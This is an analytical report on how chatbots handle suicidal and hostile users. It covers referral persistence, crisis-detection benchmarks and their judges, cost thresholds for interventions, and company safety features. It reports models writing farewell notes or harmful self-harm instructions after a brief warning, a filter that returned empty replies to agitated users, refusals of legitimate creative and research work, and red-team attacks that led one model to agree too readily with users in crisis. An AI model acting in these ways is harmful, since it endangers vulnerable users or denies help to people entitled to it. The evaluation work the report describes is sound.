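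Many chatbots presented themselves as the user's source of support, and those that stopped recommending outside help sooner did this more often (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). Nepal and colleagues contrast this with the training that teaches ordinary people to connect someone who is suicidal to outside help. Reiley's worry about her daughter is about this kind of substitution. The correlation is less certain than the other results because "presenting itself as support" is hard to define. Another AI model coded a sample of the replies and found it in 14.5% of them, while the model used in the study found it in 35%.

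Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated the advice, and the least persistent dropped it, so hardly any found out why the user had said no.

The audit tested chatbots with a scripted user instead of real people. This user had no history or circumstances, refused because it was scripted to, never softened, and gave no explanation when the chatbot asked for one. The results therefore don't show how often real people refuse or which reply would have helped them. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

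Their definition of persistence could also count a chatbot as having given up even if it responded to a refusal by asking what went wrong the last time the user rang a helpline, as long as it recommended nothing in that reply. Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they don't think repeating the recommendation is enough either.

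### Repeating the referral or asking why

A repeated referral gives the user the same information, which helps only if they missed it or have changed their mind. Asking why they don't want the referral can reveal an obstacle that the chatbot could help with. The user who is sick of hotlines might say they waited on hold for an hour last year, are afraid of the police turning up, or only want to check a dose. Each of these answers calls for a different reply. A manipulative user could make up an obstacle but would gain little, because the chatbot would respond with more suitable help, not with the information it had withheld.

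The Koko trial is the best evidence that asking users why they decline help can work. Users in the treatment group who said they were unlikely to try the crisis services could pick a reason from a menu and read a short reply to it. Those who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. In the follow-up, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, which had received only the list of services.

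Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the surveys, but the study has weaknesses. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, the app relied on their own reports of what they had done, and one of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. The menu also left out a common reason, that people thought they were in no danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers could not tell whether these people were wrong, and feared that contradicting them would put them off.

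Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a similar approach with less success. Their treatment group received a reply tailored to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the control group received the usual general advice. In the treatment group, 33.1% clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treatment group rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but people often don't act on such intentions.

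The Dutch result suggests only that the tailored reply added little. It is not evidence against asking people for their reason, because both groups were asked. Across the two groups, about a third of the people who had said they were unlikely to contact the helpline clicked through to it a few minutes later, so their first answer was not final. The question may have helped, or some of them may have been wavering anyway. To settle whether asking helps, a trial would have to compare it with simply repeating the referral, and neither of these trials did.

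Motto and Bostrom tested another form of persistence. They randomly divided the 843 patients who had declined treatment into two groups and wrote to the patients in one group up to 24 times over five years. In each short letter, the hospital team said it hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the patient. The letters did not ask for anything or repeat the offer of treatment. During the first two years, the suicide rate was about twice as high among patients who received no letters as among those who received them. The evidence for a real effect was fairly weak (a one-sided p-value of 0.04), and the difference disappeared by the fourteenth year.

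Only 11 of the 389 patients in the letter group asked the team to stop. About a quarter wrote back warmly, including one who called the writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and concluded that the writer's interest must be sincere. The letters came from someone who had interviewed the patient for hours in hospital, so a chatbot could not count on the same effect. But some patients who had refused treatment, and were then too embarrassed to return, later asked the letter writer for help getting back.

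## How chatbot tests measure missed crises

Researchers test chatbots on conversations with invented users who they have decided beforehand are in danger, which makes missed crises easy to count. But recognising a crisis and responding well to it is a different skill from telling distressed users from manipulative ones, and readers can easily mistake a good score on the first for evidence of the second.

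A multi-turn evaluation tests a chatbot over a whole conversation. It usually combines a simulated user, the chatbot, a rubric that defines good and bad replies, a judge that applies the rubric, and clinicians who check the judge. VERA-MH, the test whose simulated users often left in apparent frustration, has all five.

Belli and colleagues wrote 100 personas for VERA-MH, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. They randomly assigned other characteristics, including age, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each persona in two separate conversations of up to 30 turns.

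A second language model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The judge checks for the most serious faults first, and the first fault it finds in each area determines the rating, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". The chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault.

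VERA-MH evaluates only the text a model returns, not anything else an app might do, such as showing a crisis banner or alerting staff. Transluce got access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the models that outsiders usually test differ from the apps most people use.

### Whether the judge is right

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the VERA-MH judge with human clinicians. They generated 90 conversations from an earlier set of ten personas, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was used.

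The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, and three other models used as judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

These figures are much better than those of the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies on eight broad qualities. The narrow questions probably helped. But the clinicians also trained together and all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The researchers also worked for Spring Health and held equity in it.

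When two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one question can move a rating from the top to the bottom. Of the 106 ratings where most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the best judge caught 90 and the worst caught 82, so a developer who relied on one judge would miss between 15% and 23% of them.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that raters agree more when the questions are narrow. For this test, made by the company Scale AI, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist for each. When three clinicians applied the checklists to chatbots' final replies, their agreement was 0.64. When they rated individual replies simply as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, their agreement was about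 0.03, close to chance. The researchers discarded those ratings, so they could not say at which point a conversation had gone wrong.

### How realistic the simulated users are

Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the simulated users' overall presentation as mostly realistic, with a median of 4 out of 5. They found the users' communication less convincing, with a median of 3, and remarked that the users repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have said, which seems to help.

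The simulated users also did not always behave as their personas required. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and in nearly all the mismatches the user seemed safer than intended. Ratings of how openly users disclosed their thoughts matched only 36.5% of the time, when random guessing among the three levels of openness would match about a third of the time. VERA-MH may therefore provide little evidence about guarded users, who are the easiest to miss.

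*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires. For two of the models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, the real people's answers were between 2.1 and 4.4 times as diverse, depending on the questionnaire and how the researchers described the patient. If simulated users in conversations are similarly uniform, a chatbot could do well with typical distressed people and still fail with unusual ones.

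Simulated users' reactions are an especially artificial part of these tests. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. They began leaving in frustration after Belli and colleagues instructed them to leave unhelpful conversations. These reactions therefore depend heavily on the instructions, and can't show how often distressed people thank a chatbot or leave.

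DistressBench avoids this problem because clinicians wrote the users' messages, but they wrote them in advance. The user's second message is the same whether the chatbot's first reply was kind or insulting, so the reply cannot calm the user or make them angry.

### Three ways to miss a crisis

A chatbot can miss a crisis by not noticing it, by noticing it without acting, or by acting badly. A single score can hide which of these happened. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians made 270 ratings in each area, and found some faults far more often than others:

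| Failure | What the chatbot did | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Failed to recognise or respond to signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Noticing without acting | Did not establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe | 53.3% |
| Noticing without acting | Did not give a specific crisis service open at all hours | 15.2% |
| Acting badly | Diagnosed the user with a mental health condition | 10.0% |
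| Acting badly | Shared information about possible suicide methods | 3.7% |

The 1.5% comes from only four ratings, so the true rate could be quite different. The division between the first two failures is also approximate, since a chatbot that didn't notice the risk wouldn't have asked about it either. Still, these chatbots noticed signs of danger far more often than they followed up with the question crisis-line workers are trained to ask.

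### Not noticing

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by Mpathic, a company that works with AI developers on safety. Fifty clinicians role-played 300 conversations with six leading models. Clinicians rather than an automated judge scored the replies, according to GeekWire. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly.

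Researchers have to infer from a chatbot's reply whether it noticed a user's distress, which makes noticing hard to measure. The clinicians who checked DistressBench agreed on only 75.1% of the items about recognising distress, less than for any other part of the checklists. Rein and colleagues think the items were ambiguous. Some clinicians may have wanted the chatbot to state that the user might be suicidal, while others may have accepted a reply that acted on the danger without naming it.

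Across the 25 models in DistressBench, the median model met 82.5% of the requirements for recognising distress, weighted by importance, and the best met 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%, so its replies often showed no sign of recognising a crisis.

Experts can also disagree about whether a message shows a crisis at all. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) had four experts sort 206 messages from public mental health datasets into six kinds of crisis or none. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The experts rarely disagreed in this way about the other kinds of crisis, except risk-taking. A chatbot's false-negative rate for anxiety would therefore depend heavily on whose labels the researchers used.

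### Noticing without acting

In 35.3% of the DistressBench conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards outside help that the clinicians had specified. That figure can include conversations where the model referred the user to help. A model could encourage someone to call a crisis line and still fail because the checklist also required a more specific service or a safety step.

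Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had encouraged the user to seek human help at some point, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. Applying the 5.5% with no such encouragement to the 35.3% gives about 2% of recognised crises with no redirection. In the other failures, the redirection was incomplete, too general or not repeated.

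Some of these failures are debatable. The judges scored only the chatbot's last reply, and in 25 of the 120 multi-turn conversations examined, the chatbot had recommended help earlier but not in that reply. Leaving it out may be a mistake if the user is in immediate danger, but it might be sensible if the user has just said they are sick of hotlines, as long as the chatbot keeps asking about safety. In the audit by Nepal, Heo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 did roughly this after a refusal.

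The models often favoured replies that lost marks on the clinicians' checklists. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies to the same user, one the model's own and one that met a requirement it had missed. The models usually chose their own. When given the requirement, they could nearly always identify the reply that met it. After excluding one model that was a poor judge of replies in general, the researchers attributed 85% of the lost marks to requirements that models could apply but did not favour. Of the models' explanations about missing referrals and other resources, 39.4% included an argument that the omission was right. These results suggest that the models lost marks more because of their standards for a good reply than because they couldn't spot a missing referral, but they don't establish whether the models' or the clinicians' standards are better for users.

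The same failure can be more dangerous when users make indirect requests. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models, mostly small or older ones, on about 2,000 messages. When users asked for information without saying they were in crisis, the models sometimes gave neutral, factual answers even though they could label the same message as a sign of crisis. The researchers described this pattern but didn't measure how often it happened. The models also saw only the user's words, without any chatbot replies, so the test can't show whether they would have understood a reaction in context.

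A missing crisis banner can result from either of the first two failures. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review published by the app company veisund, Moen (2026) reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. Unless we know how the chatbot decides when to show the banner, we cannot tell whether it missed the danger in the other ten cases or recognised it but applied too high a threshold.

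### Acting badly

Transluce tested models released between May 2024 and July 2026 on 14 behaviours relevant to mental health. To make its simulated users more realistic, it used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real conversations. The weakness with farewell notes and creative tasks was common. According to Axios' *Study*, a news report on the results, most models were too willing to help even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

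In these cases, the chatbot may express concern, recommend a crisis line and then write the farewell note in the same reply. A test that checked only for a referral would count this as a success. Transluce still considers this behavior an improvement on older models, which were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing concern. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues similarly found that harmful replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often began with a brief warning and then gave harmful instructions. Grok 4 Fast received the worst possible rating for 17.5% of its replies to messages about self-harm.

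In DistressBench, by contrast, the median model met 94.5% of the requirements to avoid harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the user or reducing immediate distress. The two tests' results are compatible because the tests put chatbots in different situations. Some users in Transluce's test wanted help with a task, and completing it could be harmful. DistressBench users were mainly seeking support, so an inadequate reply was more likely to be harmless but unhelpful.

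Longer replies also scored better in DistressBench, because they had more chances to meet a requirement. The highest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted requirements. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and after an adjustment for length it fell from first to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, since safety plans take up space, but someone in crisis may not read such a long reply.

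### Silence for agitated users

One result from DistressBench bears directly on hostility. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, and these silences were concentrated among agitated users:

| Type of conversation | Attempts that ended with an empty reply |
|---|---|
| Escalating distress | 34.2% |
| Distress triggered by trauma | 20.7% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.8% |
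| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |

The empty replies came back much faster than real ones, and 46 of the 718 conversations ended with an empty reply on all three attempts. Rein and colleagues concluded that a filter was blocking them. They could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may not have encountered it.

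Rein and colleagues interpret the pattern as a filter reacting to surface hostility when it should react to danger. The table supports this, but something besides anger may also have triggered the filter. DistressBench also labels each conversation by how far the user has moved towards acting on their thoughts, and silence was much more common at the planning stage (17.8%) than at the stage of having thoughts (2.4%).

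DistressBench was designed to include only users in distress, so whenever a chatbot gave no reply, whatever the trigger, it failed someone who needed one. A test that treated refusal as the safe response would have counted all of these failures as successes.

The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, was silent in only 1.7% of attempts, and its overall score rose from 69.4% to 71.6%. But on the 668 conversations that both versions answered, it scored 72.6%, compared with 74.9% for the earlier version. The overall score rose because the new version answered more people, even though its replies were slightly worse by this measure.

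### Single messages and longer conversations

Chatbots usually score lower in conversations than on single messages. In DistressBench, the average was 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. Chatbots may become less careful as a conversation goes on, but the conversations may also have been harder or their checklists more demanding. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

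*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes SIM-VAIL, a test that rates a chatbot's replies throughout a conversation. It paired nine consumer chatbots with 30 kinds of simulated user, each with a psychiatric vulnerability and a particular aim for the conversation. Across 810 conversations, newer models did better, and risk tended to accumulate over several turns.

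Clinicians and researchers who tested OLMo-2, an openly released language model, found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased. A user who revealed such signs and then became frustrated or left would be reacting partly to the chatbot's lack of encouragement.

Even DistressBench's longer conversations are short compared with the ones some people have with chatbots. Rein and colleagues therefore added 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which specialists tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, behave badly. They succeeded in 18, and the most common fault was agreeing too readily with a user in crisis. These were deliberate attacks on a single model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

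### False negatives in real conversations

Simulated users can't show how often chatbots miss real people in danger. Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for mental health support, looked for such cases in more than 20,000 real conversations with its chatbot and reported a false-negative rate of 0.38%. The researchers included Slingshot employees, so the company was partly assessing its own product.

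That rate is a share of the conversations an AI judge flagged as involving risk, not of all conversations in which a user was really at risk. Nobody knows how many of those there were. If the chatbot and the judge both overlooked a user's distress, the calculation would leave out that conversation.

In a hypothetical version of the audit, the judge flags 800 of 20,000 conversations, and the chatbot failed to respond properly in three of those 800. The measured false-negative rate is 3 divided by 800, or 0.38%. If the other 19,200 conversations include 20 people at risk whom both the chatbot and the judge missed, the true rate is 23 divided by 820, or 2.8%, about seven times as high. The two systems could plausibly miss the same people because both are language models, which tend to struggle with indirect signs of distress.

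The rate can also look too low if the judge flags many harmless conversations. If it flagged 1,600 conversations and still found only three failures, the rate would halve to 0.19%, even though the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

Clinicians could check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but they would need to read a very large number. If they read 1,000 and found nobody at risk, the 95% upper limit on the share at risk would still be about 0.3%, or 58 people among the 19,200. Clinicians would also miss anyone whose messages give no sign of danger.

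Real conversations can show things that simulations can't, such as how common risk is among a chatbot's users and how those users express it. Bentley and colleagues want to use real conversations to check VERA-MH, in which users at risk are far more common than in real life.

### What a test of intent would need

A chatbot can score well on these tests by treating everyone as if they were in danger, so a high score does not show that it can infer intent. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that assumed all 100 personas were at risk would miss nobody who was. For the ten who are not at risk, its detection of risk would be rated "suboptimal", but not potentially very harmful. The milder rating is reasonable for a safety test, since overlooking a suicidal user is usually worse than asking an unnecessary question.

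A test of intent would also need manipulative users, and these evaluations include few or none. VERA-MH has ten no-risk personas as a comparison group, but none of them pretends to be suicidal to get something. DistressBench's "intent" label records whether a user describes specific harm or only vague unhappiness, not whether the user is honest. Every SIM-VAIL user has a psychiatric vulnerability, whatever they want from the conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues gave all their simulated users the same refusals, as a test of intent requires, but all of those users were suicidal.

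It is also odd to use these tests as evidence that chatbots can detect pretence, because every simulated user is a language model or a scripted character presenting a false state. To do well, a chatbot has to respond to invented distress as if it were real, so one that detected pretence perfectly and dismissed anyone who was pretending would fail nearly every conversation.

A better test would pair distressed users with manipulative users who react to an intervention in the same way. For example, both might receive the same crisis-line referral and reply, "stop giving me hotlines and just answer", but their earlier messages would differ. Researchers could then measure how often a system flagged each group as manipulative and calculate the likelihood ratio of a flag.

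The hard part would be deciding what the earlier messages should say. As with annotators' labels, a system that reflected the designers' assumptions about how manipulative users write would score well even if real people behave differently. To avoid this, researchers would need real conversations where they had learned the user's intent some other way, and those are scarce.

Some pairs should also be identical throughout, so that no system could tell the users apart. For these pairs, the test would have to measure whether the same reply was acceptable for both users.

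## Costs of error and responses that suit both readings

When a chatbot cannot tell two users apart, it has to give both the same reply, and the best reply depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Dismissing a suicidal person as manipulative is a much worse mistake than offering a crisis line to someone who lied about having an awful month.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a system must either treat a user as distressed or not, and p is the probability that the user is in genuine distress. If the system doesn't treat them as distressed, it risks a false negative, or miss, and the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it does, it risks a false positive, or false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Treating the user as distressed is the better choice when

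p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 divided by 51, or about 2%. The threshold rises to about 9% if a miss is only ten times as bad, and falls to about 0.2% if it is 500 times as bad. The ratio is partly a moral judgement, so no experiment can settle it, but people who disagree widely about it will still get fairly low thresholds.

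A low threshold means accepting many false alarms. Of 50 users who are each just above the 2% threshold, about 49 will get support they didn't need.

The 2% threshold also limits how much a user's reaction can matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 ambiguous conversations, 80% of all users were distressed, compared with 73% of those who pushed back against a referral. Both figures are far above 2%, so the system should respond the same way before and after the reaction. To bring the probability of distress below 2%, a reaction would have to be 200 times as common among manipulative users as among distressed ones. The comparable ratio for the average lie-detection program is about 2.9.

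Reactions matter more when the starting probability is close to the threshold. If 50 of 1,000 users are in danger, a reaction about 2.6 times as common among the other 950 would lower the probability from 5% to 2%. Hostility is probably not that much more common among users who aren't in danger. Even in the earlier example where it was the strongest evidence against danger, a hostile user had a 3.4% chance of being in danger.

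The 2% threshold does not justify offering everyone a crisis line, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet and gives no sign of distress should just get that help.

### A threshold for each response

Treating a user as distressed can mean anything from asking one question to sending the police, and these responses need different thresholds of evidence. If a distressed user doesn't get one of these responses, the error is only as serious as the harm that the response would have prevented. Repeating a phone number that the user has already refused might prevent very little.

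The threshold for each response is therefore its cost to someone who doesn't need it, divided by the sum of that cost and its benefit to someone who does. These costs and benefits are invented:

| Response | Cost if the user doesn't need it | Benefit if the user does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the user is safe | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Offer a crisis line | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Alert a person the user has chosen | 50 | 200 | 20% |
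| Send the police | 300 | 300 | 50% |

The order is easier to defend than the numbers. A police visit can save someone's life, but it can also frighten them, put them in hospital against their will and discourage them from telling anyone next time. Those harms reduce the benefit even for people who are in danger.

The choice of response must also depend on the probability of the specific condition the response is meant for. Asking about safety suits anyone who may be suffering, but sending the police is meant for someone who may be about to die. If a user has an 80% chance of being distressed and a 1% chance of being about to attempt suicide, the decision to send the police should be based on the 1%.

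Asking first also helps with later decisions. Crisis-line workers ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing before they consider calling an ambulance, so they seldom have to choose the most drastic response based on one ambiguous message.

### What misses and false alarms cost

The worst result of missing a crisis is a death. The Raine family and others have sued OpenAI over deaths, and the courts have not decided whether the company is liable. Missing a crisis can have serious consequences even when the chatbot did not cause the crisis. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she hid from her therapist, so those conversations contained a warning her therapist never got.

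Companies also face legal costs when they miss a crisis. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), someone injured because a company broke the state's rules on companion chatbots can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An unnecessary referral does not break those rules. A company that considered only its legal costs would therefore set its threshold for referrals lower than is good for users and offer hotlines to many people who were merely having a bad day.

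False alarms are less visible, but there is some evidence of the harm they do. Users in the FAccT study felt ashamed, insulted or suspicious after replies that misread them. A psychologist in the same study lost some clients' trust by reporting that they were suicidal. Those reports weren't false alarms, but an unnecessary report could do the same damage.

An excessive response can also discourage other people from seeking help. Fear of being put in hospital already deters some suicidal people from doing so. If chatbots became known for sending the police, some users in danger would presumably hide it, so the policy would cause missed cases as well as false alarms.

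Even a low rate of emergency dispatch would affect many people. Crisis Text Line calls the emergency services in fewer than 1% of conversations. If OpenAI called them for 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in its 2025 estimate, that would mean about 12,000 visits a week. It is unclear how many would be unwanted or unnecessary. Crisis Text Line's volunteers ask people about their plans before calling, whereas a system that acted on flagged messages alone would not.

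OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes notifying the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others, and OpenAI seems to reserve this step for such cases. For users who may harm themselves, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of acute distress, but they do not get access to the conversations.

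Each unnecessary referral could also make later ones slightly less useful. Someone who has seen a crisis-line number beneath ten harmless conversations may not notice it in the eleventh, when they need it. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for giving a referral than for asking a question.

### Dangerous information and false purposes

A chatbot can also mistakenly give dangerous information to someone who has invented a harmless purpose. This differs from failing to notice distress, because the user may be suicidal but may also be calm and planning to hurt someone else.

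This decision should depend on how likely the information is to lead to harm, and the user's honesty matters only so far as it affects that probability. A user who truthfully says they want to die should not get the figure, and someone who would do no harm with it might still lie about their purpose out of embarrassment.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same dangerous detail, all with harmless explanations, and five of them would use it to hurt themselves or someone else. If withholding the detail does 1 unit of harm to each of the other 995 people and prevents 1,000 units of harm in each of the five cases, withholding it is better when more than about 0.1% of the people asking would use it to hurt someone. Here the share is 0.5%, so the chatbot should withhold it from all of them.

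Refusing the rest of the request is harder to justify. If doing so causes a harmless user another 20 units of loss and prevents only another 20 units of harm, the threshold is 50%, and the chatbot should help with everything except the detail. OpenAI takes roughly this approach with what it calls "safe completion", in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest.

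If users can look the detail up elsewhere, withholding it prevents less harm, but harmless users also lose less. If half of those who intend harm and half of the harmless users would find it anyway, both effects halve and the threshold for withholding it stays the same. Availability elsewhere is a stronger argument against withholding if people who intend harm search harder than everyone else.

The definition of dangerous detail also has to be narrow, because some information about doses keeps people safe. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is too much may already have taken more than they should. A chatbot that refused to discuss doses at all might fail to tell that person to get medical help immediately.

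### A reply that does not depend on sincerity

In most ambiguous conversations, the chatbot should withhold dangerous details, offer support, ask directly about safety and keep talking, whether or not the user is sincere.

In the opening example, the user asks how much of a prescription medicine is too much and then writes, "stop giving me hotlines and just answer". The chatbot could acknowledge that they don't want another phone number. It could say plainly that it won't name a dangerous amount, and that the label or a pharmacist can tell them the limit for their prescription. It could then ask whether they have taken more than prescribed and whether they are thinking about killing themselves.

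This reply would affect the four kinds of user differently:

| User | What they gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to die and will admit it when asked | A chance to talk about it, without the dangerous figure | The answer they asked for |
| Wants to die but gives a harmless reason | Another chance to say so | The answer they asked for |
| Takes the medicine and wants to know the safe limit | A reliable place to find it | A little time, and perhaps some patience |
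| Invented the awful month to get the figure | Some undeserved sympathy | The answer they asked for |

Knowing which user this is would help only if it changed the reply, and here it would change very little. The chatbot could avoid asking the user who only wants the safe limit about suicide, and perhaps discuss the label in more detail. It could be less sympathetic to the user who invented the awful month, but that would benefit nobody.

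The user's answer matters more than their tone. If they have taken too much medicine, the chatbot should urge them to contact emergency services or a poison helpline at once, even though they are sick of being given phone numbers. If they are thinking about suicide, it can ask about a plan and the means, suggest putting the medicine out of reach, and ask who could be with them tonight. It can also ask what went wrong with the hotlines.

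If the user says no, the chatbot can go back to the medicine and the lost sleep. It should treat the denial as provisional, as crisis-line workers do, and ask again if something new suggests danger. Asking again after every message would make a reasonable question as irritating as the hotline. An insult alone reveals little about the danger, so if that is the user's only answer, the chatbot can calmly try a different question.

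Nobody seems to have tested this whole reply against the alternatives. The best-supported part is the direct question about safety, which suicidal callers to the American lifeline seemed to value. But those callers had chosen to talk to someone about a crisis, unlike a person who opened a chatbot to ask about a medicine.

Some users will leave anyway, and a manipulative user may try another chatbot. Continuing to talk is also risky, because a chatbot that never mentions outside help again could become a substitute for it. The chatbot should therefore return to the subject later, preferably with a different suggestion. The four-part reply is not enough for someone who describes an attempt in progress or makes a credible threat against another person. Those users need an urgent response, and the chatbot still shouldn't start by trying to establish whether they are sincere.

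### Novelists and researchers

A chatbot can easily be too restrictive with a novelist who wants help with a chapter in which a character takes an overdose. If it refuses the whole request, it fails to help with legitimate work and may imply that the novelist is ill or lying. It can instead withhold only the dose, which few readers will miss, and still help with the character's thoughts, the ambulance and the family's reaction.

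Whether the chatbot should ask the novelist about their own safety depends on what else the novelist has said. A request for help with a chapter may not reach even the 0.5% threshold on its own, but it probably would if the novelist had already described an awful month. Chatbots can't exempt creative work altogether, because a real crisis can surface in a creative request. A farewell letter to the user's own parents also differs from a chapter of a novel, even if the user calls it fiction.

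A researcher may lose more, because someone studying poisoning might need the exact figure and will have to get it from a medical database or a colleague. The chatbot can still discuss the study's design, statistics and ethics, but the policy gives a worse service to someone who has done nothing wrong. The chatbot can reduce the harm by saying what it has left out, so that the researcher doesn't mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

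In Anthropic's published tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of benign requests, or about one in 1,300, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. These are older models, but the rates are very low.

Anthropic's refusal rates for benign requests probably don't cover the novelist, though. Those requests were on topics such as suicide prevention research. Anthropic put fiction, some research and indirect expressions of distress in a separate "ambiguous" category, and gave no refusal rate for it. Its tests of longer conversations check for both oversharing and excessive refusal. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of those scenarios, but that figure doesn't show how many of the failures were excessive refusals.

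### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described a way for ChatGPT to use signs of danger from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier statements that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

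OpenAI reported large gains in tests that it designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Risk that emerges across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The figures are improvements in the rate of safe responses, and OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the improvements are relative, a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as 50% gains. But the chatbot would still fail in seven out of ten cases after the first rise, compared with one in ten after the second.

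In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score suggests that some summaries contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treated someone in a later conversation. OpenAI also found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the comparison did not measure false alarms among people like the novelist, whose conversations can look dangerous.

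A factual note from earlier conversations should help when an abusive user is in distress. If someone writes on Monday that they want to die and swears at ChatGPT on Thursday, the note could keep ChatGPT from overlooking the suicide risk because of the insults. A note that called the user manipulative could have the opposite effect, as a past diagnosis did in Lewis and Appleby's experiment. OpenAI describes the notes as factual, which suggests that they should record what the user said and leave out judgments of the user's character.

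OpenAI's enforcement rules could be harder on the same user. OpenAI may prohibit threats, harassment and attempts to get around its safeguards, and it aims to revoke access immediately once it decides that an offence merits a ban. A suicidal person who threatens an ex-partner, or keeps trying to get around a refusal, could break these rules. Trained reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user can appeal, but OpenAI describes no general exception for users at risk of suicide. A ban might be justified to protect another person, but it would also end a conversation in which the user might have asked for help.

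### Anthropic's banner and its rule on abuse

On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a classifier that scans conversations for signs that a user may need support. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, the user sees a banner with ways to chat with a trained person or call a helpline. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

The banner also appears for some people who are probably not in danger. Anthropic's published protocol includes fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, as well as users who want advice on helping someone else. So the novelist may see the banner even if Claude is confident that the chapter is fiction. Showing it is reasonable because someone using fiction to describe their own situation sees where to get help, while the novelist can ignore it and keep writing, though repeated banners will be more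 of a nuisance over a year of work on a novel.

An abusive user can also see the banner if something they write suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. "Stop giving me hotlines" might not be enough on its own. The protocol also describes Claude as designed to remain supportive and encourage human contact when users express distress, and it does not require them to be polite.

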